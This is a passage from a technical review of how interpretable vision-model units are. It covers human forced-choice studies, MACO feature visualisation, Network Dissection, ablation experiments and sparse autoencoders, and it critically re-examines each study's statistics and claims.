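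Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that a square of fixed size limits how precisely it can cover the part of an image that drives a unit. Their results also come from only 18 units in one network and one visualisation method. In a more recent protocol, from Colin, Oliver and Serre's *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (2026), people see a feature visualisation and maps of the important regions, then predict where in a new image the feature will activate, rather than choosing between two squares. This task is more demanding, but it also tests where a unit responds, so two explanations that point to the same place would still receive the same score.

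### A better visualisation method, tested on classes

Researchers can also use the occlusion task to compare visualisation methods. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) adapted it in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* to test MACO, which they had developed because the older method produced poor images for large modern networks. They found that the older method's images for a vision transformer contained far more fine, high-frequency detail than photographs do.

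MACO prevents this by fixing part of the image in advance. A Fourier transform splits an image into wave patterns, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Human recognition of objects depends mainly on phase. MACO therefore sets the magnitudes to their average over natural photographs and optimises only the phases:

φ* = argmaxᵩ E[ a(τ(F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ)))) ]

Here r contains the fixed magnitudes and φ the phases, and F⁻¹ turns them back into an image. E is the average over random transformations τ (crops and added noise). An optional mask fades out the regions that the optimisation changed least. Fel and colleagues point out that realistic images do not necessarily explain a network well, so they needed a test with people.

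They recruited 191 participants online and analysed 174, after excluding 17 who scored significantly below chance. Each person saw images made with the older method, MACO images with the mask, MACO images without it, or no visualisations. The units were the outputs for 19 ImageNet classes, such as peacock, broccoli and cowboy boot, in two convolutional networks (VGG16 and ResNet-50) and a vision transformer. Every participant completed 57 trials, one for each combination of class and network.

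Fel and colleagues analysed the results as odds, the ratio of correct to incorrect answers. Compared with no visualisations, MACO images with the mask doubled the odds of a correct answer, and MACO images without it multiplied the odds by about 2.5. The difference between the two versions was not significant. If people without visualisations were right 60% of the time, for example, these effects would bring them to about 75% and 79%.

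MACO images also helped significantly more than images made with the older method, which did not differ significantly from no visualisations. Fel and colleagues' conclusion that the older method does not help people understand deeper models is too strong. The differences they report imply that it raised the odds of a correct answer by about 30%. In the 2021 study, the rise from 60% to 67% was significant, and it amounts to an increase in the odds of about 35%. The two experiments may well have found the same small benefit.

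Participants found the vision transformer significantly harder to predict than either convolutional network. It is less certain whether MACO helps as much with the transformer as with the other two. Fel and colleagues chose a statistical model that assumes each kind of visualisation has the same effect on the odds of a correct prediction in all three networks. A model without this assumption fitted almost equally well once they adjusted for its greater complexity.

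### Why class outputs are easier than hidden units

A network's designers name its "broccoli" output and train the network to make that output high when an image shows broccoli. Someone who recognises broccoli in the visualisation therefore already knows most of what the task requires and only has to check which square covers the broccoli. A hidden channel has no assigned name or purpose, and it may respond to a texture people have no word for or to several unrelated things.

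This makes guessing easier. In a pilot study with 42 people, Fel and colleagues placed the squares as in the original task, and participants without any visualisations were right 83% of the time, compared with 60% for hidden units. The harmless square often landed on the background, so the one on the object was the obvious answer. In the main experiment, they therefore put the harmless square on an object of another class or on a different part of the same object.

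This change made the task harder to solve by guessing, but many trials still depend on recognising a familiar category. MACO's advantage over the older method may come mostly from people recognising the object in its images more easily. That helps when visualising classes, but researchers would have to repeat the experiment on randomly chosen hidden channels to find out whether MACO also helps with units whose meaning nobody knows in advance.

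## Are newer and larger vision models easier to understand unit by unit?

Borowski and colleagues' study and its 2021 follow-up with covered photographs both used hidden units from GoogLeNet, a 2014 network with 6.8 million learned parameters. Vision models have since become much larger and more accurate. In their 2023 study of scale, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether the units had also become easier to understand. They gave people the forced-choice test on units from nine models. With natural exemplars, people did about equally well on all nine.

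### Why scale might have helped

Models trained on more data tend to make decisions more like people's. Researchers measure this similarity with error consistency, which is high when a model and a person get the same images wrong more often than their accuracies alone would predict. A model with high error consistency may rely on features people also use, such as an animal's shape rather than the grass behind it. If so, people should find it easier to recognise what its units respond to.

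Superposition is another reason to hope that larger models are easier to understand unit by unit. A larger model has more units, so more of its features could each have their own unit, and fewer units would respond to several unrelated things.

Neither argument is conclusive. A model can make the same mistakes as people for different reasons, and a larger network may use its extra capacity to represent more features instead of separating the ones it already has.

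### What the nine models compare

| Design choice | Models |
|---|---|
| Size | From GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million) |
| Width and depth | GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50, DenseNet-201 |
| Building block | ViT-B (transformer), ConvNeXt-B (convolutional) |
| Training data | ResNet-50 and ViT-B with about 1 million ImageNet photographs, and CLIP versions of both with 400 million images from LAION, a collection from the web |
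| Adversarial robustness | ResNet-50 in an ordinary and a robust version |

An adversarially robust model resists tiny, deliberate changes to an image's pixels that would make an ordinary model give a wrong answer.

Some of these comparisons isolate a single factor better than others. The two versions of ResNet-50 in the last row share an architecture and differ in their training. The CLIP models also share their counterparts' architectures, but they learn to match images with captions instead of assigning labels, so the comparison mixes the effects of the amount of data and the kind of training. The effect of size is the hardest to isolate, because GoogLeNet and ConvNeXt-B differ in almost every respect. The range of sizes is also modest. The largest vision model at the time had 22 billion parameters, about 250 times as many as ConvNeXt-B, but its developers had not released it.

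### Units, photographs and participants

Zimmermann and colleagues drew 84 units from each model, choosing a layer at random and then a unit within it. A model's score is therefore closer to an average over its layers than over its units. If one layer has 64 channels and another has 2,048, each channel in the narrow layer is 32 times as likely to be sampled.

The eligible layers in most convolutional networks were the convolution and normalisation layers and the outputs of blocks with skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. In GoogLeNet, the team used only the last layers of each block, as earlier studies had done. In the transformers, they used only the feedforward layers, which process each patch of the image separately.

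The photographs came from ImageNet's training set, which contains about 1.28 million images. For each unit, the 180 most strongly activating photographs were the reference images for 20 possible trials, and the next 20 were the query images. The weakly activating images came from the other end of the ranking in the same way. Three people answered each of ten of these trials, which gave 30 answers per unit.

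The participants were experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each completed 40 real trials and five easy catch trials, and nobody saw the same unit twice. Testing each model with each kind of explanation required 63 people (84 units × 30 answers per unit / 40 trials per person).

The researchers chose the number of units after a pilot study in which they and other members of their laboratory took the test. GoogLeNet and the robust ResNet-50 differed by about ten percentage points, and the standard deviation between units was about 15 points. The researchers decided that a ten-point difference would matter in practice, and calculated that they needed 86 units per model to have a 95% chance of detecting one. They used 84 because that gave a whole number of participants.

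### Making feature visualisations for other models

Researchers had developed feature visualisation largely on GoogLeNet, and the usual settings did not work well on other models. The best settings varied between models and layers, and sometimes between units in the same layer. Using GoogLeNet's settings everywhere would have put the other models at a disadvantage, so Zimmermann and colleagues automated two choices for each unit.

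The program took at least 2,500 optimisation steps and stopped when the size of the gradient, averaged over a long stretch of recent steps, was no longer falling.

The other was how much weight to give to making a unit's images differ from each other. Too much weight produces varied images that no longer activate the unit strongly. The program searched for the largest weight at which the synthetic images still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph did. It tried weights of 1, 10, 100 and so on until one failed, then repeatedly halved the remaining interval. If 100 worked and 1,000 failed, for example, six halvings would narrow the interval from 900 to about 14. One round of image generation took between 2 and 90 minutes on a graphics processor, depending mostly on the width of the layer.

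This procedure equalises how strongly the images activate their units, but the rest of the method came from work on GoogLeNet. GoogLeNet may therefore have kept some advantage in the trials with synthetic images.

The standard method produced no coherent images for the two vision transformers. An existing adaptation produced intelligible images, but only when it added large amounts of noise, which Zimmermann and colleagues regarded as a random search for activating images. They therefore tested the transformers only with natural exemplars. MACO, which Fel and colleagues designed partly for transformers, appeared in the same year.

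### About 80% for every model

With natural exemplars, people chose correctly in about 80% of trials for every model, close to the 84% in the earlier online test of GoogLeNet.

No model scored higher than GoogLeNet, and ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B scored lower. Zimmermann and colleagues write on their project's web page that GoogLeNet is "still more interpretable than eight state-of-the-art vision models". That claim is too strong, because most differences between models were not statistically significant when tested with natural exemplars, and GoogLeNet's units came from a narrower selection of layers.

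The models' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but it had no visible relation to how interpretable their units were with natural exemplars. With feature visualisations, more accurate models tended to score lower on interpretability. The team also ranked the models by how closely their behaviour resembled people's, and the more human-like models did not have more interpretable units. This counts directly against the argument from human-like decisions, at least for these nine models. It is weaker evidence about superposition, which the experiment did not measure.

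Natural exemplars helped people more than feature visualisations in all seven models that allowed the comparison. The robust ResNet-50 was the most promising case for feature visualisations, since a robust network should have fewer meaningless patterns that excite its units. Its feature visualisations helped people significantly more than those of the ordinary ResNet-50, and more than those of every other model except GoogLeNet, but they were still far less helpful than natural exemplars.

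People's confidence was also a poorer guide to their accuracy with synthetic feature visualisations than with natural exemplars. Confident answers were correct more often than hesitant ones for almost all models when people saw natural exemplars, but for at most two models when they saw feature visualisations.

### Differences within a model

Similar averages can hide differences between layers. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between a layer's depth and the average score of its sampled units. The correlation was small and not significant for seven of the nine models, including the ordinary ResNet-50 (0.16) and ViT-B (0.26). For the CLIP versions, it was 0.39 and 0.64, both significant. The researchers suggest that training on very large datasets may make later layers easier to interpret and earlier ones harder, an effect of scale that a model's overall average would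 hide.

Individual units differed much more in how easy they were to understand than models did, and the team looked for simple properties that might explain why. They expected a unit to be easier if its activation was concentrated in one part of the image, since people could then see what to look at. They also expected rarely active units to be easier, because they might respond to something specific. Neither property reliably predicted people's scores.

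### How precise are the scores?

If a unit scores p from n independent answers, the usual approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a unit that scores 0.80 from 30 answers, this gives an interval of roughly 0.66 to 0.94. Two units scoring near 0.80 would have to differ by about 0.20 before chance became an unlikely explanation. The true intervals are probably a little wider, because three people answered each trial and a confusing pair of photographs could mislead all three. A ranking of a model's 84 units would therefore put many pairs in the wrong order.

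Model averages are much more precise. An average over 84 units has a margin of error of about three points (15 × 1.96 / √84), assuming the pilot study's standard deviation of 15 points between units. The margin for the difference between two models is about four and a half points. The data can therefore rule out the ten-point gain the team had defined as important more convincingly than a gain of two or three points. The same group's later web page, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, still calls the 2023 comparison "a noisy average".

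Colin and colleagues tested whether it is better to add units or to add answers per unit. They repeatedly drew smaller samples from data on 80 neurons of DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from images without labels. The standard deviation of the average was 1.4 points when they kept 30 neurons with all their answers, and 2.8 points when they kept all 80 neurons but only three answers about a single image for each. Assessing a whole model requires many units, whereas a question about one particular unit requires many answers about it.

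More data would not remove a bias in the test itself. When Colin and colleagues used uninformative reference images, so that people could answer only by exclusion, exclusion worked better for ResNet-50 than for ViT-B/32. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Measured against what people achieved by exclusion, ResNet-50 was 23 points higher and ViT-B/32 was 27 points higher, which reverses the order. Both gaps between the models are too small for either order to be reliable, but the reversal shows that differences of a few points between architectures can come from the format of the test.

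### What happens with less extreme photographs

In the main experiment, the strongly activating query image was always among the top 200 of 1.28 million photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with less extreme query images for ResNet-50 and its CLIP version. They took the strongly activating image from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations ("medium"), the 95th ("hard") or the 85th ("very hard"), and made the weakly activating image less extreme in the same way. The reference images still came from the extremes.

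The trials are easier than these names make them sound. A photograph at the 99th percentile ranks around 12,800th, but it still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of the dataset. A good explanation should let people tell it apart from one near the bottom of the ranking.

Accuracy with natural exemplars nevertheless dropped sharply between the easy and medium trials, and fell further as the photographs became less extreme. The paper plots these averages without printing their values, but describes the first drop as drastic. It tested feature visualisations on less extreme photographs only for ResNet-50, and accuracy fell close to chance.

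Almost every unit became harder to understand when the photographs were less extreme, but a unit's score with extreme photographs was a poor guide to how much harder it became. Some of this unpredictability must come from random error in both scores, which weakens any relation between them. The team also mistakenly used some different units at different difficulty levels, keeping only 63 of 80 the same throughout. Accuracy fell just as rapidly when they analysed only those 63.

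The harder trials would be unfair if units had separate kinds of response. For example, a unit might respond very strongly to cat faces and moderately to car bonnets. The reference images would then all show cats, but the query image might show a car, and nobody could be expected to choose it. Zimmermann and colleagues reasoned that such a unit would have separate peaks in its distribution of activations. They plotted the activations of 15 randomly chosen GoogLeNet units, and each distribution had a single peak with a smooth tail.

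This is only weak reassurance, because the harder trials used units from two other models, and a mixture of causes can produce a smooth distribution. For example, if cats activate a unit somewhat more strongly than cars on average and the two ranges overlap, the combined distribution can easily have one peak.

However, this objection does little to make the explanation more useful. If a unit responds to both cats and cars but its exemplars show only cats, they leave out part of what the unit does. The drop in accuracy is therefore evidence against extreme exemplars as an explanation of a unit's whole behaviour, whether the cause is the choice of images or the unit's having several meanings.

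### The dataset and the cost of testing a whole network

The team released its data as ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability, or IMI. They describe it as the first dataset of psychophysical interpretability measurements to cover several models and explanation methods. It contains more than 130,000 responses for 767 units, each with the participant's choice, confidence and reaction time, as well as the query images and explanations. About 76,000 responses passed every quality check. (The first release, *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), had slightly fewer, with more than 120,000 responses in total and 69,000 that passed.)

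The team excluded 43% of the responses, about a fifth of those only because the worker had taken part before. The checks resembled those of the 2021 study and excluded, among other people, those who needed too many attempts at the practice trials. Some of them may have been attentive but bad at the task, so the remaining participants may do slightly better than the general public would.

The whole study cost about $12,000 in participant payments and platform fees. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost around $25,000. At $2.79 per set of 40 trials, pay for usable answers would be about $14,600, and fees and discarded work presumably account for most of the rest.

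A well-funded laboratory could afford this once, for a small network and one kind of explanation. It could not repeat it after every change during training, as optimising a network for interpretability would require. Zimmermann and colleagues released the dataset mainly so that others could develop automatic measures and check them against people. In 2024, the same group used one such measure on more than 70 million units from 835 models and found that units were less interpretable in models that classified images more accurately (*Measuring Per-unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*). Human answers for 70 million units would cost about $250 million at the price per unit in the GoogLeNet estimate.

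### Human studies of newer models

All nine models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones. Colin and colleagues ran the largest human study comparing newer vision models, testing six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, were trained to label images. The other four were foundation models, which learn from very large datasets and serve as a basis for many tasks: DINOv2, its successor DINOv3, and CLIP and SigLIP, which both learn from images and text.

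Colin and colleagues tested sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. For one photograph from each of 559 categories, they selected the three features that contributed most to each model's prediction. This gave about 5,900 different features across the six models. Their results therefore concern the features that matter for classification, while the 2023 study sampled units at random.

Participants saw nine exemplars, a MACO visualisation and maps of where the feature was active in each exemplar. They then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be. The score depends on how active the feature is at that place. Let p be the share of the image's pixels with activity no higher than at the clicked point, and p_μ the same share for the image's average activity. The score is

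s = 0.5 · p / p_μ, if p < p_μ

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ), otherwise

If 70% of the pixels are at or below average activity and the click lands on a point more active than 85% of all pixels, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.30 = 0.75. Colin and colleagues call 0.5 the chance level, but it is the score for clicking on a point of average activity. Random clicks would average 0.75 − 0.5p_μ, which is 0.40 in this example. A person who always clicks on the most prominent object may well score above 0.5 without understanding the feature.

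| Model | Median clicking score (× 100) |
|---|---|
| ViT-B (labels) | 86.0 |
| ViT-S (labels) | 80.3 |
| CLIP | 79.7 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 |

All four foundation models scored significantly below ViT-B, which is about the same size. In a second task, people described features in words, and the foundation models again did worse. However, the photographs and the choice of features both came from ImageNet classification, which may favour models trained to assign labels. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, although it had the lowest clicking score.

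The effect of size is less clear. ViT-B scored higher than the smaller ViT-S on the clicking task, but people's descriptions of the two models' features received equal plausibility ratings from a computer model. One pair of models is too few to show whether larger models are easier to understand, and Colin and colleagues acknowledge that their results might change at larger scales.

They also conclude that interpretability is unrelated to how well a model performs, but six models are too few to show this. With so few, a correlation must be about 0.8 or stronger, in either direction, to be statistically significant, and the correlations with ImageNet accuracy were between −0.48 and −0.60. These results are compatible with no relation, but also with a considerable decline in interpretability as accuracy rises.

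The best predictor of a model's clicking score was how tightly its features concentrate on small regions of the image (correlation 0.91). In the 2023 study, a similar property had failed to predict which neurons were easy to understand. The tasks may explain the difference, since a compact region helps when people have to say where a feature is active. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2. This suggests that training can improve interpretability without reducing performance, although the two models also differ in other ways.

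*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that interpretability varies strongly between common models, contrary to the idea that they hardly differ, and is usually lower for vision transformers and for smaller, less accurate convolutional networks. These comparisons use computed measures of how clear and how similar a unit's exemplars look. User studies supported the measures, but coherent exemplars do not guarantee that people can predict a unit's response to ordinary images.

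Feature visualisation has also improved since 2023. In *VITAL* (2025), 58 participants rated how closely generated images resembled photographs that activate the same neuron, and far more of the new method's images than MACO's received high ratings. Producing images that resemble these photographs is less of an achievement than helping people predict what activates a neuron, especially when researchers could show people the photographs instead.

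Other human tests of newer models are much smaller. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports a study of two sparse autoencoder features from a DINO model, one for leafless branches and one for bodies of water. The 21 initial participants described each feature and then rated how active it would be in 16 regions of ten photographs. The researchers used only two features because even those took people 25 minutes on average.

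## Should an interpretability method have to work on any unit?

Zimmermann and colleagues drew their units at random, so a score of about 80% describes how well people can predict an average unit. Some researchers would call this an unfair test of a method. If a network mixes several unrelated meanings in one unit, that unit may have no short, true explanation, and failure to explain it may not reflect a flaw in the method.

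### Why generality matters

Readers who see ten convincing explanations in a paper cannot tell from them whether the researchers looked at ten units or ten thousand. Borowski and colleagues found at most a small advantage for hand-picked channels, but their samples could have missed a moderate one. Random sampling takes the choice of units away from researchers. Testing every unit would do the same, but it is impractical in human experiments on large networks.

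Safety is another reason to want a method that works on any unit. Elhage and colleagues want to be able to say that a model will never deliberately deceive people, and they think the most promising route is to list all of its features. A method that explains most units and skips the rest can't support such a claim, because the skipped units may carry the behaviour that matters. A random sample of units can be used to estimate how well a method works on average, but it is a poor way to search for something rare. If 2% of a network's units were of some dangerous kind, a random sample of 84 would contain none of them nearly one time in five.

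Requiring a method to work on "any unit" could mean any unit within a layer, in any layer, or in any architecture. Units within a layer are all quantities of the same kind, but early and late layers detect different kinds of things. Researchers struggled to make feature visualisation work across architectures when they moved it from GoogLeNet to transformers.

The third demand needs a qualification, because the individual numbers in a layer are not always sensible units. Elhage and colleagues group a transformer's residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to, with word embeddings, whose individual coordinates need not mean anything. A benchmark for all architectures therefore first has to define what counts as a unit in each.

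### Why some researchers prefer to choose

Olah and colleagues would rather understand a few units thoroughly. They compare interpretability to early cell biology and suggest treating a network as a natural scientist treats an organism, by making narrow claims that could turn out to be false. Their main example is a family of units in GoogLeNet that detect curves, for which they offer seven arguments:

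- Feature visualisations of these units show curves.
- The photographs that activate them most contain curves at the expected angle.
- They respond as expected to artificial images of curves, and only weakly to straight lines and corners.
- When a photograph is slowly rotated, one detector falls silent as the next becomes active.
- The weights that feed a detector are themselves arranged along a curve.
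- Later units that rely on the detectors respond to things like circles and spirals.
- Weights that the researchers set by hand, following their own account, behave much like the original ones.

No forced-choice score provides nearly as much information about a single unit. Olah and colleagues also worry that benchmarks and user studies tend to measure whether a method is useful rather than whether its claims are true. But they admit that claims about a few connected units are much narrower than claims about a model's behaviour. They also assert that the typical neuron, or at least the typical direction, is understandable. Even very careful work on curve detectors can't establish this claim about the whole population without a sample of units that weren't hand-picked.

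Polysemantic units are a serious obstacle to this kind of study. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships. Elhage and colleagues conclude that the neuron is often the wrong thing to explain. They trained a small network to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. When the features were common, each neuron handled one feature. As the features became rarer, more neurons handled several, until all of them did.

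Many neurons fell in between, with a large weight on a primary feature and smaller weights on secondary ones. The inputs that activate such a neuron most would nearly all show the primary feature, while moderate activations would have mixed causes. This may be one reason people did worse with less extreme photographs. On this view, a low score can be a correct finding about the network.

A unit with several meanings may still have a short explanation. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives the hypothetical example of 100 neurons that each represent some feature of Python code and some feature of romance novels. "This kind of code or that kind of novel" would describe any of them well enough. GoogLeNet's channel for cat faces, car fronts and cat legs also has a usable description. A method that finds only one of the meanings has missed something it could have found. Having several meanings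 excuses the failure only when the list of meanings is too long to be useful, and anyone who makes that excuse should have to show that the list is too long.

### Rotating a layer's axes

One experiment separates the properties of a network's units from the properties of its behaviour. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared units with a collection of images in which people had labelled nearly 1,200 concepts, most of them pixel by pixel. For each unit, a program marks the regions where the activation is in the unit's top 0.5%. It then measures how well these regions M match the regions L that carry a concept's label, over all the relevant images:

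IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

If a unit marks 100 pixels, the label "dog" covers 150, and 50 pixels belong to both, the score is 50/200 = 0.25. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector if its best score was above 0.04, a lenient threshold. A layer's score was the number of different concepts its units detected.

They applied this to the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, which they had trained to recognise places. The layer has 256 units. A random rotation Q replaced each unit with a mixture of all 256. If f(x) is the layer's original output and g is the rest of the network, the next step can undo the rotation exactly:

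g(Qᵀ · Qf(x)) = g(f(x))

The rotated network therefore gives the same answer as the original for every image, but its units detected 80% fewer concepts. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. A longer version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant decline in both networks it tested.

This is strong evidence against earlier researchers' claim that random mixtures of units are as interpretable as the units themselves. It also means that two networks with identical behaviour can differ greatly in how many of their units people can name. The same method could therefore do well on one network and badly on the other, and the difference would not reflect the method's quality. So a method can't reasonably be expected to give a short explanation of every direction.

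Ordinary training choices have a similar effect. Bau and colleagues trained another AlexNet with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. Its accuracy was 50.5%, compared with about 50.0% for the standard version, but it had significantly fewer concept detectors.

Some failures come from the method, however. Bau and colleagues showed online workers 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted and asked whether a phrase described most of those regions. They counted how often workers accepted the program's label, considering only units for which workers had accepted a description written by a person.

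| AlexNet layer | Units with an accepted human description | Program's label accepted, among those units | Implied share of all units |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57 of 96 | 37% | 22% |
| Third | 247 of 384 | 54% | 35% |
| Fifth | 194 of 256 | 71% | 54% |

The last column is the product of the other two. It is a minimum, because the program's labels may also have suited some of the remaining units. In the first layer, people could describe 57 units, but the program failed on most of them because its list had too few suitable terms for colours and textures. A human description is therefore a practical check on the claim that a method failed because a unit can't be explained. The lack of a description doesn't confirm that claim, because a unit that nobody has described yet may still have a good description.

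### Do easily described units matter more?

Leaving some units unexplained would cost little if the network hardly used them. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested something close to this. They measured each unit's class selectivity,

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest its average for all the others. The result is 1 for a unit that responds to a single class and 0 for one that responds equally to all of them. They then fixed the unit's activation at zero and measured how much worse the network became.

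A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of the damage caused by removing it. In a small network that classified handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the two was 0.095. In a convolutional network for small photographs it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm, although nearly all of this relation came from the early layers. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective units was no more harmful than removing others. Morcos and colleagues inferred that methods that look for a single unit's ideal input may be misleading.

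This goes further than their data, as they partly acknowledge, because they did not measure selectivity for features. A curve detector is easy to describe, but curves occur in objects of nearly every class, so its class selectivity would be low. The experiment shows that units devoted to one class are not especially important, but it doesn't test whether units with a short description are important.

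Average accuracy can also hide a unit's importance to particular classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed a unit that responded to beds from a network that distinguished 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. With 365 classes, a 23-point drop in one class lowers the average by only about 0.06 points.

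In the layer that contained the bed unit, removing a single unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points for more than half the units. The largest drop across 365 classes will look large partly by chance, so Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions, which did less damage to individual classes. Removing more selective units tended to do more harm to the worst-affected class. The two studies are compatible because a selective unit can matter a great deal for a few classes while hardly affecting average accuracy.

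Both depend on removing units from a trained network, which has learned to rely on them. Leavitt and Morcos instead discouraged class selectivity during training. They found that networks did not need it to perform well, and that in some cases it hindered them. So a network can work well without class-selective units, but these units may still matter in a network that has them.

### Directions found by clustering

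If neurons are often the wrong units, better ones should exist. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) looked for them in an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They used K-means, an algorithm that sorts data into groups, to find 256 clusters of similar activation patterns. They took one direction from each cluster and compared these directions with the layer's 256 neurons.

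Their interpretability index for a direction u is the average similarity between the five images that activate it most:

II(u) = average of sim(xⱼ, xₖ), for j, k = 1, …, 5

The similarity measure, LPIPS, compares how two images activate another image network. If the top images look alike, a person should find it easier to see what they share.

The clustered directions had a higher index than the neurons, even when Klindt and colleagues used only the lowest-scoring half of the neurons. Neurons that look meaningless individually can therefore contain a clearer pattern together. The directions also did better in a simulated forced-choice test, in which a program picked the query image most similar to any of nine reference images. Their advantage was largest when the program compared only colours and smallest when it compared class labels.

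For most pairs of neurons, their sum had a lower index than the better neuron alone, so combining neurons does not help in general. This fits the rotation experiment. Together, the two studies suggest that neurons are easier to interpret than random mixtures, and that some carefully chosen mixtures are easier to interpret than neurons. But the studies used different networks, layers and measures, and nobody has yet shown this whole ordering in a single study.

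The evidence from people is also indirect. Klindt and colleagues ran their program on trials from the 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues and compared its choices with the participants'. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect agreement, the program reached at most 0.71, and it matched people better in early layers than in late ones. This comparison tested the similarity measure on neurons. No participant judged a clustered direction, and the program did not use the index itself to choose.

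K-means groups images that activate the layer in similar ways. Such images probably tend to look alike, so the method partly selects for the visual similarity that the index measures. Klindt and colleagues also found a gap between clusters and neurons in untrained networks, so the gap alone can't show that training produced these directions. Later work with sparse autoencoders tested learned directions more directly with people.

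### What a benchmark should report

Someone who expects a method to work on any unit should ask for its average score on a random sample of units and the spread of scores, because an average of 80% could mean either that people score 80% on every unit or that they understand 60% of the units perfectly and guess on the rest.

If a method may leave some units unexplained, evaluating it requires two further numbers. The first is coverage, the share of all units on which people score above a threshold that the researchers set in advance. With only 30 answers per unit, many units near the threshold will land on the wrong side of it. The second is the share of the network's behaviour that the explained units account for. This second number becomes essential when a method defines its own directions, since it could define only easily explained ones and reach 100% coverage of its own units.

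Suppose a layer has 100 units. Method A explains 40 of them, and people score 95% on each. Method B explains all 100, and people score 85% on each. On units without an explanation, people guess and score 50%. Suppose also that A's 40 units account for 90% of what the layer contributes to the network's output.

| Measure | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over explained units | 95% | 85% |
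| Units with a score of at least 80% | 40% | 100% |
| Average over all units | 68% | 85% |
| Average weighted by contribution | 90.5% | 85% |

A leads if the benchmark ignores the units A skipped. Counting them puts B ahead, because A's average falls to 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 50 = 68. Weighting the units by how much the network uses them puts A ahead again, with 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 50 = 90.5. If the 40 units had accounted for only 40% of the contribution, B would have kept its lead. If a paper printed only the first row, readers could not tell these cases apart.

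The contribution of a set of units is hard to measure, because adding up the damage from removing each one separately can give a badly wrong estimate. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) cites evidence that removing two neurons together often does more damage than the two separate removals combined. For instance, if two units do the same job, either can replace the other, so both will look useless when removed one at a time.

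It is better to switch off all the unexplained units together and see how much performance survives:

share = (A_explained − A_none) / (A_full − A_none)

Here A_full is the accuracy of the whole network, A_explained the accuracy with only the layer's explained units working, and A_none the accuracy with none of the layer's units working. If these are 50%, 35% and 0.3%, the explained units account for about 70% of the layer's contribution. This figure depends on how the other units are turned off. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average activation did more damage than fixing them at zero. Overall accuracy can also hide the loss of a whole class, as it did with the bed unit, so a benchmark should report the share for individual classes too.

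## Are sparse autoencoder features easier for people to understand than neurons?

The forced-choice experiments may have asked people to interpret the wrong units, and clustering suggested that some directions in a layer are easier to understand than its neurons. Researchers now mostly look for such directions with sparse autoencoders. The available comparisons favour the resulting features over neurons, but few studies have had people judge both.

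### How a sparse autoencoder works

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on a language model with a single transformer layer. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each token, the 512 neurons in this model's feedforward layer produce a list of 512 numbers, x. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, turns x into a longer list of feature activations:

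f(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild x from them:

x̂ = b_d + Σᵢ fᵢ(x)dᵢ

Here Wₑ is a grid of learned weights, b_d and bₑ are learned offsets, and dᵢ is the direction that belongs to feature i. The version that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely had 4,096 features, eight for every neuron. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λΣᵢfᵢ(x)

averaged over billions of tokens. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the sparsity penalty, grows with the total activation of the features. Every direction has length one, because otherwise training could shrink the activations and lengthen the directions to compensate.

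Suppose a layer has two neurons, and texts about cats produce the activations (1, 0) while texts about cars produce (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron responds to both subjects. If the features point in the same directions as the neurons, reconstructing the car activations requires feature activations of 0.6 and 0.8, for a penalty of 1.4λ. A single feature pointing in the direction (0.6, 0.8) reconstructs them with an activation of 1, for a penalty of λ. The penalty is therefore lowest with one feature for cats and another for cars.

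Many newer autoencoders replace the penalty with a fixed limit, keeping only the k largest feature activations for each input. Colin and colleagues used such a design for their vision transformers, with 38 active features out of 3,840 or 7,680. The original penalty has the disadvantage of shrinking the activations of the features it keeps, according to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026).

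### Why each feature should have one meaning

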